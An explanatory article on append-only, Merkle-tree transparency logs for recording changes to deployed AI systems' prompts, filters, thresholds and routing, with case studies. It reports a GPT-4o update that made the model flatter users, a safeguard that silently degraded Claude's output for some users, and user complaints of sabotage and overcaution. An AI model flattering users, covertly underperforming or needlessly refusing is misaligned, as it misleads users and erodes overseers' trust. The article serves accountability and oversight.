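# Append-only transparency logs for AI deployment configuration changes

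## Silent changes to deployed AI systems and the case for a log

An append-only transparency log is a public record that people can add to, but outsiders can detect if anyone, including the organisation that runs it, removes or rewrites an entry. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates, through a scheme called Certificate Transparency, and some software makers use them for the programs they ship. A log for AI would record every change that a provider (the company that serves an AI system) makes to the settings the system runs under. These settings affect a model's output, so what people get from it can change even when its weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same. A provider can change the settings at any time without telling anyone.

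### What happens to one request

Together the settings make up the *deployment configuration*, which is everything set at serving time that shapes an AI system's answers. Most of it affects even a single request. Suppose a user asks a chat assistant how much of a painkiller is safe after drinking. Routing rules send the question to a group of servers running a particular model version. Software there prepends a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. An input filter, often a smaller model, scores the question for danger. The main model then writes an answer, under settings that control how long it reasons and how random its word choice is. An output filter scores the draft, and the system blocks it if the score is above a threshold. If the draft scores 0.74 for medical risk and the threshold is 0.80, the user sees the answer. If the threshold were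 0.70, the user would get a refusal, even with the same question and the same model.

The system prompt, thresholds, routing rules and default reasoning effort are lines of text or single numbers that an engineer can replace on live servers in minutes. Swapping in another finished model takes longer because the servers have to load different weights, and teaching a model new behaviour requires a training run. A developer can even make two products from one model by changing its settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two "configurations" of one model. Fable, the one for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

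### Changes that users noticed first

Someone edited the system prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, according to a statement by xAI, the company behind Grok, reproduced by Neowin (2025). For several hours, Grok raised a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and users noticed, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. By 16 May, xAI had said that the edit directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and invited the public to comment there on every change, according to the statement carried by IT-Online. It also promised extra checks and a round-the-clock monitoring team, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking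 about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. The Decoder (2025) noted that the company had blamed an unauthorised prompt edit for another incident in February.

A log would have shown this edit only if Grok's servers had blocked any prompt that lacked a log entry. An entry with a time and a fingerprint of the new text would then have existed before the first strange reply. If logging had been one more step in the review, the person who skipped the review would have skipped the log too. The log would still have listed the old prompt, and only outside tests of Grok's answers could have exposed the mismatch.

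Three weeks earlier, on Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, finishing the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that users were remarking on it by the weekend. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff could see by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. OpenAI also conceded that it had not announced the update, because it expected the changes to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little information about them.

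A log would have held at least three entries here: the new model version, the prompt edit and the return to the old version. Readers would have learned from the first entry that the model changed on 24 April, but almost nothing about how. OpenAI did not know either. Its offline evaluations and A/B tests (trials on a small share of users) looked good, it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and the only warning came from expert testers who felt the model was slightly off. The Sunday-night entry would have been more useful if it included the text of the prompt edit, because an instruction meant to curb flattery, added two days after a model update, is good evidence of what the provider thinks has gone wrong.

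Accidental changes in the systems that run the models are harder to catch. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces weeks of poor answers in August and September 2025 to three bugs. On 5 August, a routing error began sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. Deployments on 25 and 26 August introduced two more bugs. A misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and new code for choosing the next word triggered a dormant bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, increased the misrouting. It peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during the episode.

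Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month because the first reports looked like normal variation in user feedback and its evaluations did not detect the problem. Its privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company released the fixes between 2 and 16 September, with one cloud platform still to follow, and closed its public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September.

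A log that covered serving code and routing rules would have dated the deployments and the load-balancing change, which were deliberate, but it would not have identified any of the three bugs. Nobody could have logged the compiler fault, because nobody knew about it, and any entry for 5 August would have described a routing set-up that engineers believed to be correct. But Anthropic admits that when complaints jumped on 29 August, it did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. A customer with a dated list of changes could have noticed that the dates matched.

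Three further changes, this time in the software around the model, degraded Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten long waits. A dialog in the product explained the change. Users disliked it, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.
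- On 26 March it shipped code to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. Through a bug the code cleared it at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a system-prompt line that capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final responses at 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. A broader evaluation then showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

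A log would have suited the third change almost ideally, because anyone could have read the new line on the day it went live and suspected it. The entry for 26 March would have misled readers, because it would have described what the engineers meant the code to do rather than what it did. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the Claude Code system prompt, and it has built tools that make such changes easier to audit. These controls are internal, and outsiders cannot inspect the results.

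On 8 October 2026, the data-deletion company Redact noticed text in WhatsApp's help pages that browsers never displayed. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026), written by Redact's founder, reports 102 hidden blocks on 80 of the 545 pages, most of them harmless. One instructed an AI not to recommend any data protection authority to people who had lost their phone or number and could not delete their account. Another barred references to privacy laws such as the GDPR when a user mentioned a lawyer or a court, even if the user had brought those laws up. WhatsApp told the magazine WIRED, which reported the findings, that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug had put them in the pages. The notes were still there on 15 October and gone by 18 October.

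*WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026) opens with the question of how long the orders had been live, which has no public answer. A log of the chatbot's instructions would have supplied the date, provided WhatsApp counted notes stored among its help texts as part of the configuration. WhatsApp has removed the notes from the pages, but outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot still receives them, which a log could also help show.

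### What providers publish now

Some of this information is already public. Of the major AI companies TechYes had checked by May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were among the few that published their system prompts, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. Providers also issue release notes and run status pages, which can be sparse. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), as first posted on 27 October, listed three affected services but no cause.

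Dated model names go further. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* (tairc) explains that a dated Claude name always refers to one fixed model version, while Google's "latest" names move to newer models as they come out. If a public agency tests a model on Friday and gets different answers on Monday, it needs a record of versions to tell whether the provider updated the model or its own test was flawed. But a dated name fixes only the model, and all the faults of August 2025 arose in the systems around it.

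The weakness of these pages is that their owner can edit them. Anthropic did so openly in June 2026. Its system card for Claude Fable 5, dated 9 June, described a safeguard against people using the model to develop competing frontier models. According to the original wording, quoted by Willison (2026), the safeguard would make Claude less effective through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", without showing users that this was happening. (Steering vectors push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction; parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts a small set of weights.) Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026), which also reported the criticism that followed and the company's decision to make the safeguard visible. Anthropic revised the card on 11 June. In the changelog of the *System Card*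 (2026), it acknowledges that an earlier version described different safeguards and lists a footnote it deleted.

Anthropic kept that changelog by choice. A reader who wants the old wording needs a copy that someone else happened to save, just as anyone checking the WhatsApp story needs the Internet Archive's captures of 9 and 18 October. The matter came up again in November, when users complained that Claude was sabotaging their work, including AI research (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work*, 2026). Anthropic denied this, saying that it had removed the undisclosed safeguards in June and that an overcautious model explained some of the recent reports (Levytam, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*, 2026). Users' evidence of the removal is the company's statement and a document that the company can rewrite.

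The owner of a GitHub repository can also change a prompt file silently by replacing the repository's history. A website can serve different text to different visitors. Even if nobody has changed the published prompt, readers can't tell from the page whether the servers run it.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Three tools from cryptography deal with the rewriting of records. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of data. The widely used SHA-256 turns any input, whether one number or a whole model, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one comma in a system prompt gives a completely different one. Different inputs with the same hash must exist, but nobody knows a practical way to find them, and brute force would take around $2^{128}$ attempts. Anyone who saved the hash of a prompt in May can check in October whether the text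 a provider hands over is the same prompt.

A *digital signature* ties a statement to whoever holds a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if the message has been changed. A provider that signs "the prompt with this hash went live at 10:15 UTC" cannot plausibly disown the statement later, unless it argues that someone stole its key. The statement may still be false. A provider can also sign two contradictory statements, but anyone who has both can prove that it did.

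A *commitment* is a hash that fixes some content without revealing it, so that others can check the content when the provider discloses it later. Providers have reason to hide a filter threshold, because publishing it would help people evade the filter. A plain hash would not hide the threshold. If it lies between 0.00 and 1.00 in steps of 0.01, an outsider can hash all 101 candidates and see which one matches. The provider therefore picks a long random number $r$, joins it to the content $m$ and publishes $c = H(r \,\|\, m)$, where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means "followed by". An outsider who doesn't know $r$ can no longer find $m$ by guessing. When an auditor asks to see the setting, the provider hands over $r$ and $m$, and the auditor recomputes $c$, which would not match the published value if the provider had substituted a different threshold.

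A transparency log combines all three. For each configuration change, the provider submits an entry containing the details or a commitment to them. The log's operator signs a statement covering every entry so far, and a Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes, lets outsiders check that each new statement only adds to the previous one. The log makes changes visible but does not prevent them. xAI's edit could still have gone live at 3:15 a.m., and GPT-4o would still have flattered users for a weekend. But once either change was in the log, the company could not have removed or reworded the entry without leaving evidence for anyone who had kept an earlier signed statement.

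## Deciding what to record and writing a log entry

A hypothetical provider runs one chat assistant that answers 20 million requests a day. Its staff and automated tools make 200 changes a day to the deployment configuration. About 120 flip feature flags (switches in the code that turn a behaviour on or off without a new release), 50 alter routing rules, 15 change thresholds, 10 edit prompt text or the list of tools the model can call, and 5 install a new version of a model or filter. Logging one entry per change produces 73,000 entries a year. A program can scan that many in seconds, and a few people can read the ones it picks out. If the provider instead logged the complete prompt that its software assembles for each request, the log would grow by 20 million entries a day. Nearly all of them would differ only in what the user typed, so an important configuration change would be very hard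 to find.

### Which changes need an entry

A component belongs in the log if the provider controls it, it persists between requests, and changing it could change the answer to at least one request. This includes prompt text, model and filter versions, thresholds, routing rules, tool lists and most feature flags. It excludes users' messages and the web pages that a search tool fetches, because the provider does not control them. It also excludes the random number used to choose each word, which does not persist between requests, and a redesigned billing page, which does not affect any answer.

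Letting the engineer who makes a change decide whether it could affect answers would be risky. OpenAI expected its sycophantic GPT-4o update to be subtle, and Anthropic regarded its load-balancing change of August 2025 as routine. A provider should therefore decide once, for each kind of component, whether changes to it could affect answers, publish the resulting list, and log every change to a listed component's bytes, whatever its expected effect. Servers can enforce this by hashing their settings before loading them and starting only if the log has a matching entry. The list should include serving code and compiler versions, since faults in both degraded answers from Anthropic's models in August 2025.

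Some prompts contain text that changes automatically, often the current date. If the provider hashed the finished text, a prompt with the date in it would produce a new log entry every midnight. The provider can instead hash the template, with a placeholder where the date goes. Anyone who has the template and knows the date can still reconstruct what the model received.

It is harder to decide how to log a list of trending topics. Suppose the example provider's software picks the topics and refreshes them every ten minutes. Outsiders cannot work out the list, and a slanted one could tilt answers on politics for millions of people. Logging each version would add 144 entries a day to the usual 200. A reasonable compromise is to log the program that picks the topics, plus one entry an hour with a single hash covering that hour's six lists. This adds only 24 entries a day, but the provider would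 have up to an hour to swap a list unnoticed before its hash is logged. If an employee removes a topic by hand, the removal needs its own entry immediately because it is a decision about what the model will see.

Reference texts that a provider stores for its chatbot also pass the test. WhatsApp's hidden instructions were in its help pages, and a single hash of all 545 pages would have changed whenever someone added or edited a note. When software adjusts a setting automatically, such as lowering reasoning effort when servers are busy, the entry should contain the rule and its limits. Outsiders still won't know when the rule was applied, so the provider could add a daily count of the requests the rule affected.

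### The fields of an entry

| Field | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Name and version of the entry type | Prevents confusion with other kinds of record |
| Service | A fixed name for the product | Groups all entries about it |
| Previous entry | Hash of the last entry for this service | Exposes a missing entry |
| Components | A hash or commitment for every listed component | Identifies the exact settings |
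| Start time | When the first server uses the new settings | Lets users match a change to odd behaviour |
| Audience | Which users or regions get the change | Covers experiments and gradual rollouts |
| Reason | One or two sentences | Fixes the explanation before results are known |
| Approver | A role and the number of reviews | Makes someone answerable for the change |
| Signature | The provider's signature over all other fields | Ties the provider to the entry |

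Most of this fits a general standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes logs of signed statements about any product. Each statement names an issuer and a subject, which here would be the provider and the service. The log checks each statement against a registration policy before accepting it, so it could reject an entry that lacks a start time or carries an unknown signature. It doesn't need to parse the content, which the issuer may encrypt. The standard makes issuers accountable for what they sign, but they can still sign false statements.

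The approver field should hold a role rather than a person's name. The log is permanent, and publishing the name of an engineer who approved an unpopular change would expose them to harassment. The provider can keep the name in its own records for investigators.

Suppose the example provider finds that its assistant answers questions about medicines too vaguely. It changes one sentence of the system prompt from "Give general information about medicines" to "State the maximum dose printed on the packet". At the same time it replaces version 7 of its medical-risk filter with version 8, and leaves the filter's threshold at 0.80. The entry, with invented hashes cut short and most components left out, would look like this:

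```
{
  "approver": "output safety lead; 2 reviews",
  "audience": "all users",
  "components": {
    "filter/medical-output": "b7d0...5e21",
    "model/main": "41fa...9c3d",
    "prompt/system": "e83b...10f7",
    "routing": "0c96...d2b8",
    "threshold/medical-output": "5a1c...77e0",
    "tools": "d9e2...3b46"
  },
  "format": "config-change/1",
  "previous": "7c1e...a904",
  "reason": "Dose answers too vague; filter 8 catches more overdose advice",
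  "service": "chat-consumer",
  "starts": "2026-11-12T10:15:00Z"
}
```

The signature accompanies the entry. Compared with the previous entry, the hashes for the filter and the prompt are new, and the other four are the same. The threshold has not changed, but a score of 0.80 from the new filter may not mean the same thing as 0.80 from the old one.

If each entry lists the hashes of all components, readers can learn the full configuration on a given day from a single entry. If entries listed only the components that changed, readers would have to replay every entry since the first, and one missing entry would make every later configuration unreliable. The shorter entries would save little space, since 40 hashes of 64 characters each take up about 2.6 kilobytes per entry and under 200 megabytes per year.

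### Fixing the exact bytes

A hash depends on a file's exact bytes, and servers can write the same settings in different ways. One server might store the threshold as 0.80 and another as 0.8. One might list the filter before the threshold, or put a space after each colon. These files contain the same settings, but their hashes differ, so a verifier would report tampering where there was none.

The usual remedy is to convert data into one standard form before hashing. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, specifies the conversion for JSON, the text format of the entry above. Software removes the spaces and line breaks between items, sorts the field names and writes every number in one fixed way, so that 0.80 always becomes 0.8. It keeps lists in their original order, which suits a list of tools because a model may behave differently if the tools are reordered.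 Numbers with too many digits get rounded, so a provider should store long identifiers as text.

The scheme leaves the characters inside a text unchanged. The letter "é" can be encoded as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and the two look the same on screen but produce different hashes. The hashes should differ for a system prompt, because the model also receives different input. A provider should hash the prompt exactly as the servers send it to the model, including every line break.

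Signatures do not detect differences in encoding. *Measuring the CBOR Framing Space of COSE_Sign1 Data-Hash Pre-images* (Templeman, 2026) varied six encoding choices in a signed 165-byte record without changing its meaning. The record was in a compact binary format that transparency logs use. All 64 versions carried the same valid signature, but each had a different hash. A standard decoder accepted them all, but when it read them and wrote them out again, it silently changed 31 back to the original bytes. If a log operator stores such a rewritten copy, the entry's published hash will no longer match the stored copy. Someone who re-encodes an entry on its way to the log could also make it seem absent to anyone searching by hash.

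Templeman's measurement left out further variations, such as field order, so a rule that bans particular encodings would always miss some. It is safer if the provider produces the standard form, then hashes and signs those exact bytes, and the operator stores them unchanged.

The hash must cover each component's name and purpose as well as its content. Suppose the provider has thresholds of 0.80 for medical risk and 0.60 for violence, and commits to the bare numbers. An auditor who asks to see the medical threshold cannot tell which commitment is the medical one. The provider could open the commitment to 0.60, the auditor's check would succeed, and the auditor would believe that the medical filter was stricter than it is. Similarly, a provider could present a cautious prompt file written for a children's product as the main one. Auditors of Meta's AI service raised a problem with file names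 in its log.

Joining the name and content directly is ambiguous, because "limit1" followed by "00" gives the same string as "limit" followed by "100". A separator or a stated length removes the ambiguity. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes signed labels for AI responses and forbids line breaks inside their fields, since a line break could make one field look like two. It also puts the record's type and version inside the signed text, so that nobody can pass off one kind of label as another. The IETF's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Hash Envelope* (2026) takes a similar precaution for signed hashes, with fields for the hash algorithm, the type of the original content and a place to retrieve it.

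### Salting small secrets

A plain hash would reveal the threshold, because an outsider can try all 101 possible values in well under a millisecond. Hashing the component's name along with the value does not help, because the name is visible in the entry.

A long text can be just as easy to guess if most of it is known. For example, Anthropic added a line with two word limits to the Claude Code prompt in April 2026. If the rest of the prompt and the wording of the line had been public, an outsider could have tried every pair of limits up to 500 by computing only 250,000 hashes.

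The defence is the long random number $r$ that the provider adds to a commitment, known as a *salt*. Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, gives a construction that also includes the field's name:

$$c = H(\text{name} \,\|\, \mathtt{00} \,\|\, r \,\|\, \mathtt{00} \,\|\, \text{value})$$

Here $\mathtt{00}$ is a byte of zeros that separates the parts. With a 128-bit salt, the outsider has $101 \times 2^{128}$ combinations to try, about $3.4 \times 10^{40}$, which would take around $10^{21}$ years at a trillion attempts a second. The IETF recommends at least 128 bits in SD-JWT, its standard for signed credentials whose holder can reveal some fields and hide others.

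Both Reilly and the IETF require a new salt for every field. If the medical and violence thresholds shared a salt, a reviewer who had seen the first opened could use that salt to find the second in at most 101 attempts. Likewise, if a provider moved a threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 and kept the salt, anyone who had seen the old value opened could find the new one.

This is a problem for entries that list every component. If the provider made a new commitment to the threshold each time, the hash would change 200 times a day and readers could not tell whether the value had changed too. In the medicine entry, the provider therefore copied the old commitment, 5a1c...77e0. It should draw a new salt only when the value changes. Reilly avoids the problem by having each revision list only the fields that changed. Under either method, readers can tell when a hidden threshold changed but not whether it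 rose or fell.

### Full text, escrow or hash alone

A provider can disclose each component at one of three levels. *Full text* lets anyone read and debate the change. This suits system prompts, which xAI and Anthropic already publish for some products. Publishing a prompt that lists forbidden topics can help attackers look for gaps. But users can sometimes get a model to repeat its prompt, so a provider should not rely on keeping it secret.

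For filters and thresholds, an *escrowed entry* makes more sense than a *hash alone*. The public sees a commitment, while reviewers named by the provider hold the value and its salt. A reviewer who receives them the day the entry is logged can immediately check that they match the commitment. With a hash alone, no outsider holds the content, so the provider could commit to nonsense and nobody would find out until someone demanded to see it, perhaps years later in court. By then the provider might say it had lost the salt, and without the salt nobody can check a value against the commitment.

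A hash alone is still useful for things no reviewer could reasonably hold, such as the weights of a large model. It shows whether today's model is the same as last month's, even if nobody outside the provider sees either. The entry should also give a public version name, and Flores advises using an exact snapshot rather than an alias that the provider can point at a newer model. In the medicine entry, the provider would publish the full prompt, place the filter and threshold in escrow, and give only a hash and a version name for the main model.

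Escrow depends on reviewers keeping secrets. Reilly proposes that the provider sign each disclosure together with the recipient's name and an expiry date, so that a leaked copy would identify the leaker. This protection is weak because a leaker can remove the signed wrapper and pass on only the value and its salt, which anyone can check against the public commitment. Reviewers should therefore receive only the fields they need.

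Reilly points out that even if a log contains only hashes, the timing and number of entries can reveal an incident before the company announces it. If the example provider replaced three filters at 4 a.m. on a Sunday, competitors and attackers would know that something had gone wrong. Reilly suggests releasing entries in batches on a fixed schedule. The delay would make the log less useful for its main purpose here, because users who see strange answers want to know what has just changed.

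### What recent proposals specify

Nobody has yet standardised a log entry for AI configuration changes. In November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, which tracks work on the general logging standard, listed one published standard, three working group drafts and 39 related documents, mostly individual drafts, which anyone may submit. Many of the related documents are about recording what AI agents do, but none has a title about changes to a deployed model's prompt or thresholds. Sato's *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* also proposes audit records of agents' sessions. Such records could show that an agent sent a payment, but an auditor would still need a configuration log to learn whether the agent's instructions had changed that morning.

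Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) cover more of a model's life in *Atlas*, a framework that keeps signed records of each step from training data to deployment and lets companies control who sees the confidential parts. They tested it on the fine-tuning of two models, so their tests largely leave out later edits to prompts and thresholds. They also assume that whoever runs the log is honest, which would be a poor assumption if the provider ran it.

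Reilly's proposal comes closest to a general register of AI systems. It is an individual Internet-Draft, first posted on 16 August 2026, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them. Under the notice on the IETF's page for a companion draft, Reilly's *AI Usage Compliance Records* (2026), they should not be cited as anything but work in progress. A builder can borrow ideas from the register draft but should not claim to comply with a standard.

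The draft defines 25 fields for each AI system. The public ones include its purpose, model version and level of human oversight. Others, such as the data it handles and the companies that process it, appear only as salted commitments. Operators correct or update a record by adding a revision, not by editing the old one. The fields are detailed enough for an inventory but too coarse to catch most changes in behaviour. For example, the Grok edit of May 2025 would not have changed any of them.

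Reilly's draft allows extra fields but forbids records from containing "prompts", even as commitments, in a list that also covers model inputs, outputs and completions. Read literally, this bans recording system prompts as well as users' messages. The aim is to protect people's private conversations, and a company's standing instructions to its own model raise no such concern. A configuration log therefore needs rules that forbid recording users' messages but require recording the system prompt. By contrast, the working version of *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide from the health-data organisation HL7 to marking AI involvement in medical records, has a document type for AI input prompts, separate from the one that describes the model.

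For a configuration log, the most useful part of Reilly's draft is its completeness statement. A register shows only what someone chose to enter, so Reilly asks the operator to sign a statement, at least every quarter, of what the register is supposed to cover, how the operator looks for missing items, which gaps it knows about and how many systems are registered. An operator may write that it relies on self-declaration alone, in which case readers should treat the register as weak evidence of completeness. The statement doesn't detect omissions, but if someone finds one, the operator has broken a signed promise.

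The example provider could adapt this every quarter in a statement that lists the kinds of component it logs, explains that servers refuse settings without an entry, and discloses exceptions, such as a cloud partner that installs its own compiler updates. The statement would also give the number of entries, about 18,200 for 91 days. Checking that number requires a separate count. *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), another individual draft on the IETF's site, explains that for records of data access, a chain of hashes exposes deleted records but not records that nobody created, so a second party has to keep its own account. For the example provider, that could be the cloud company that hosts its servers. If the host counted 18,350 configuration loads where the log implied 18,200, an auditor could ask about the 150 additional changes.

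## Building a log whose past cannot be rewritten unnoticed

Once the example provider has written its entries, the log operator (the party that runs the log and signs its state) needs to store them in a way that lets outsiders check that they haven't changed, rather than take the operator's word for it.

### From a list to a tree

The simplest design is a public list of every entry's hash. If someone alters an entry, its hash stops matching the list, but the operator can alter the list as well. Only readers who had saved the old list would notice. After a year the list would contain 73,000 hashes of 32 bytes each, about 2.3 megabytes, and readers would have to compare their entire saved copy with the current version.

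A *hash chain* lets them save much less. For each new entry, the operator hashes the previous result together with the new entry's hash:

$$c_n = H(c_{n-1} \,\|\, H(\text{entry}_n))$$

The latest result depends on every entry so far. A reader who saved that 32-byte result in May can download the same entries again in October, recompute the chain and see whether the result has changed. The "previous entry" field described earlier forms a similar chain for each service.

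Chains are slow to check, though. To prove to a regulator that the year's first entry is in the chain, the operator would have to send the hashes of all 72,999 later entries. This is no burden for a monitor, a party that downloads and reads every entry anyway, but it is far too much for an app that checks one entry with each chatbot answer.

A *Merkle tree* shortens these checks by hashing in pairs. Ralph Merkle introduced the idea in his 1979 thesis, according to Cox's *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), a detailed guide to building such logs. Take a log with eight entries. The operator hashes each one, which gives the hashes $a$ to $h$. It then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, so that $ab = H(a \,\|\, b)$, and repeats this with the results until a single hash, the *root*, remains. The letters in each name show which entries the hash covers:

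```
                  abcdefgh  (root)
                /          \
           abcd              efgh
          /    \            /    \
        ab      cd        ef      gh
       /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
      a    b  c    d    e    f  g    h
entry 1    2  3    4    5    6  7    8
```

The operator then publishes a *tree head*, a signed statement of the log's current size and root hash. Changing any entry would alter every hash above it, including the root.

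### Checking one entry

Say the provider's change to its medicine answers is entry 6. An auditor has the entry and the signed tree head, and wants to know whether the log contains the entry. The operator sends three hashes, $e$, $gh$ and $abcd$, which make up an *inclusion proof*. The auditor then does four calculations:

1. Hash the entry to get $f$.
2. Hash $e$ and $f$ together to get $ef$.
3. Hash $ef$ and $gh$ together to get $efgh$.
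4. Hash $abcd$ and $efgh$ together, and compare the result with the signed root.

If the two match, the sixth entry in that tree has exactly the bytes the auditor holds. The operator cannot fake a proof for an entry it left out or reworded, because it would have to find different data with the same hash. The auditor does not need to see the other seven entries. But the proof applies only to this tree head, so the operator could still publish a new tree tomorrow without the sixth entry.

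### Checking that the past is unchanged

A *consistency proof* exposes that kind of rewriting by connecting an old tree head to a new one. Suppose a journalist saved the tree head when the log had four entries and its root was $abcd$. The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends a single hash, $efgh$. The journalist hashes the saved $abcd$ together with $efgh$ and compares the result with the new signed root.

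A match means that the first four entries are the same in both trees, in the same order. If the operator had deleted entry 2 or swapped entries 3 and 4, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash, and the operator could not find any value to send that would make the journalist's calculation produce a match. The check does not show whether the four new entries are true or whether the provider left a change out.

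Going from four entries to eight is easy because the old root covers exactly half of the new tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) works through a harder case, from three entries to seven. In the letters used here, the old root was $H(ab \,\|\, c)$, which does not appear in the new tree. The operator therefore sends the four hashes $c$, $d$, $ab$ and $efg$. The reader rebuilds the old root from $ab$ and $c$, then the new root from all four. Since $ab$ and $c$ go into both calculations, the new log must contain everything in the old one. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach devised proofs of this kind in 2009.

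### Trees of realistic size

The number of entries in a real log is rarely a power of two, so Laurie and colleagues split the list at the largest power of two below its length, then split each part the same way. The provider's 73,000 entries would first split into 65,536 on the left and 7,464 on the right.

They also put a byte with the value 0 in front of each entry before hashing it, and a byte with the value 1 in front of each pair of hashes. Without these bytes, someone could present the 64 bytes of $e$ followed by $f$ as an entry. That entry would hash to $ef$, so that person could use the genuine hashes $gh$ and $abcd$ to make it appear that the log contained an entry nobody had submitted.

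An inclusion proof needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ hashes for $n$ entries, so doubling the log adds only one. For the provider's log, that is 17 hashes (544 bytes) after one year and 20 hashes after ten. A consistency proof can take one more hash, or 18 hashes (576 bytes) after the first year. Cox calculates that each new entry adds, on average, just under two hashes to the stored tree.

### How the web uses such logs

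Certificate Transparency brought these trees into everyday use. When someone opens a website, the site sends the browser a certificate, a signed file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to that site. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for other people's websites. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) explains that such a certificate could be used to attack a small number of users without ever coming to wider attention. Google engineers began work on a public log the same year, and the IETF published the first specification, RFC 6962, in June 2013.

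Under this scheme, a certificate authority submits each certificate to public logs, usually just before issuing it. To keep out junk, a log accepts certificates only from authorities it recognises. The log's operator returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a set time, called the merge delay, and the authority attaches this promise to the certificate. Browsers now generally reject certificates without such a promise. Monitors read every new entry, so website owners can learn of certificates they never ordered and have them revoked. Anyone who holds a signed promise can later ask for an inclusion proof, and if the operator cannot supply one, the promise is evidence against the operator.

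The IETF published a second version, RFC 9162, in December 2021. It formally replaces the first but has only experimental status, and the web's log operators did not adopt it. Newer IETF standards still refer to its description of the tree. Someone building a configuration log can use the RFC's hashing rules and proofs and ignore the parts about certificates.

### Logs of software releases

Laurie and colleagues point out that the same mechanism could log any kind of data, given a rule for what may enter. *Binary transparency* applies it to software. A phone maker, or someone who has stolen its signing key, could send one person a validly signed update with a back door. If the phone installs only releases that are in a public log, the attacker has to publish the altered version's hash there, where everyone can see it.

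The Go checksum database is a log of this type for the programming language Go. It records a hash for each version of each module, a package of code that other people can build on. In 2019, while Go's developers were still planning the database, Cox wrote that it was meant to ensure that a programmer who downloads a given version tomorrow gets the same software as today. If an author swaps in different code under an old version number, its hash will not match the one in the log. An AI provider does much the same thing when it quietly points an existing model name at new weights. A log of model names and weight hashes would expose the change, provided someone could check the weights that the servers use.

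Google keeps logs for the system software of its Pixel phones and for its own Android apps. In 2026 it rebuilt the app log with a different signature method. It froze the old log at 1,797,152 entries instead of converting it, published the final root hash and left the log online so that people can still check older apps. An AI provider will eventually have to do the same. No consistency proof can connect two separate trees, so the provider could use the switch to drop embarrassing records. To prevent this, it should record the old log's final tree head as the first entry of the new one.

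### Serving the log as plain files

Early certificate logs kept their data in large databases and computed each proof on request. According to *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025), Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues most of the web's certificates, was paying almost a million dollars a year in cloud costs for its logs. Each database covered six months of certificates and took up 7 to 10 terabytes. One test log failed when it reached the database software's size limit. Downloading a whole log could overload it, so operators restricted download speeds, which slowed the monitors that were supposed to catch bad certificates quickly.

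Newer logs store the tree as ordinary files called *tiles*, which each hold up to 256 neighbouring hashes. Other files contain the entries. The reader works out which hashes a proof needs, downloads the tiles that contain them and assembles the proof, instead of requesting it from a server. A full tile never changes, so any web host can store and serve copies. Readers do not have to trust the host, because hashes from an altered tile would not produce the signed root. transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* lists the Go database and the Pixel log among the systems that already work this way.

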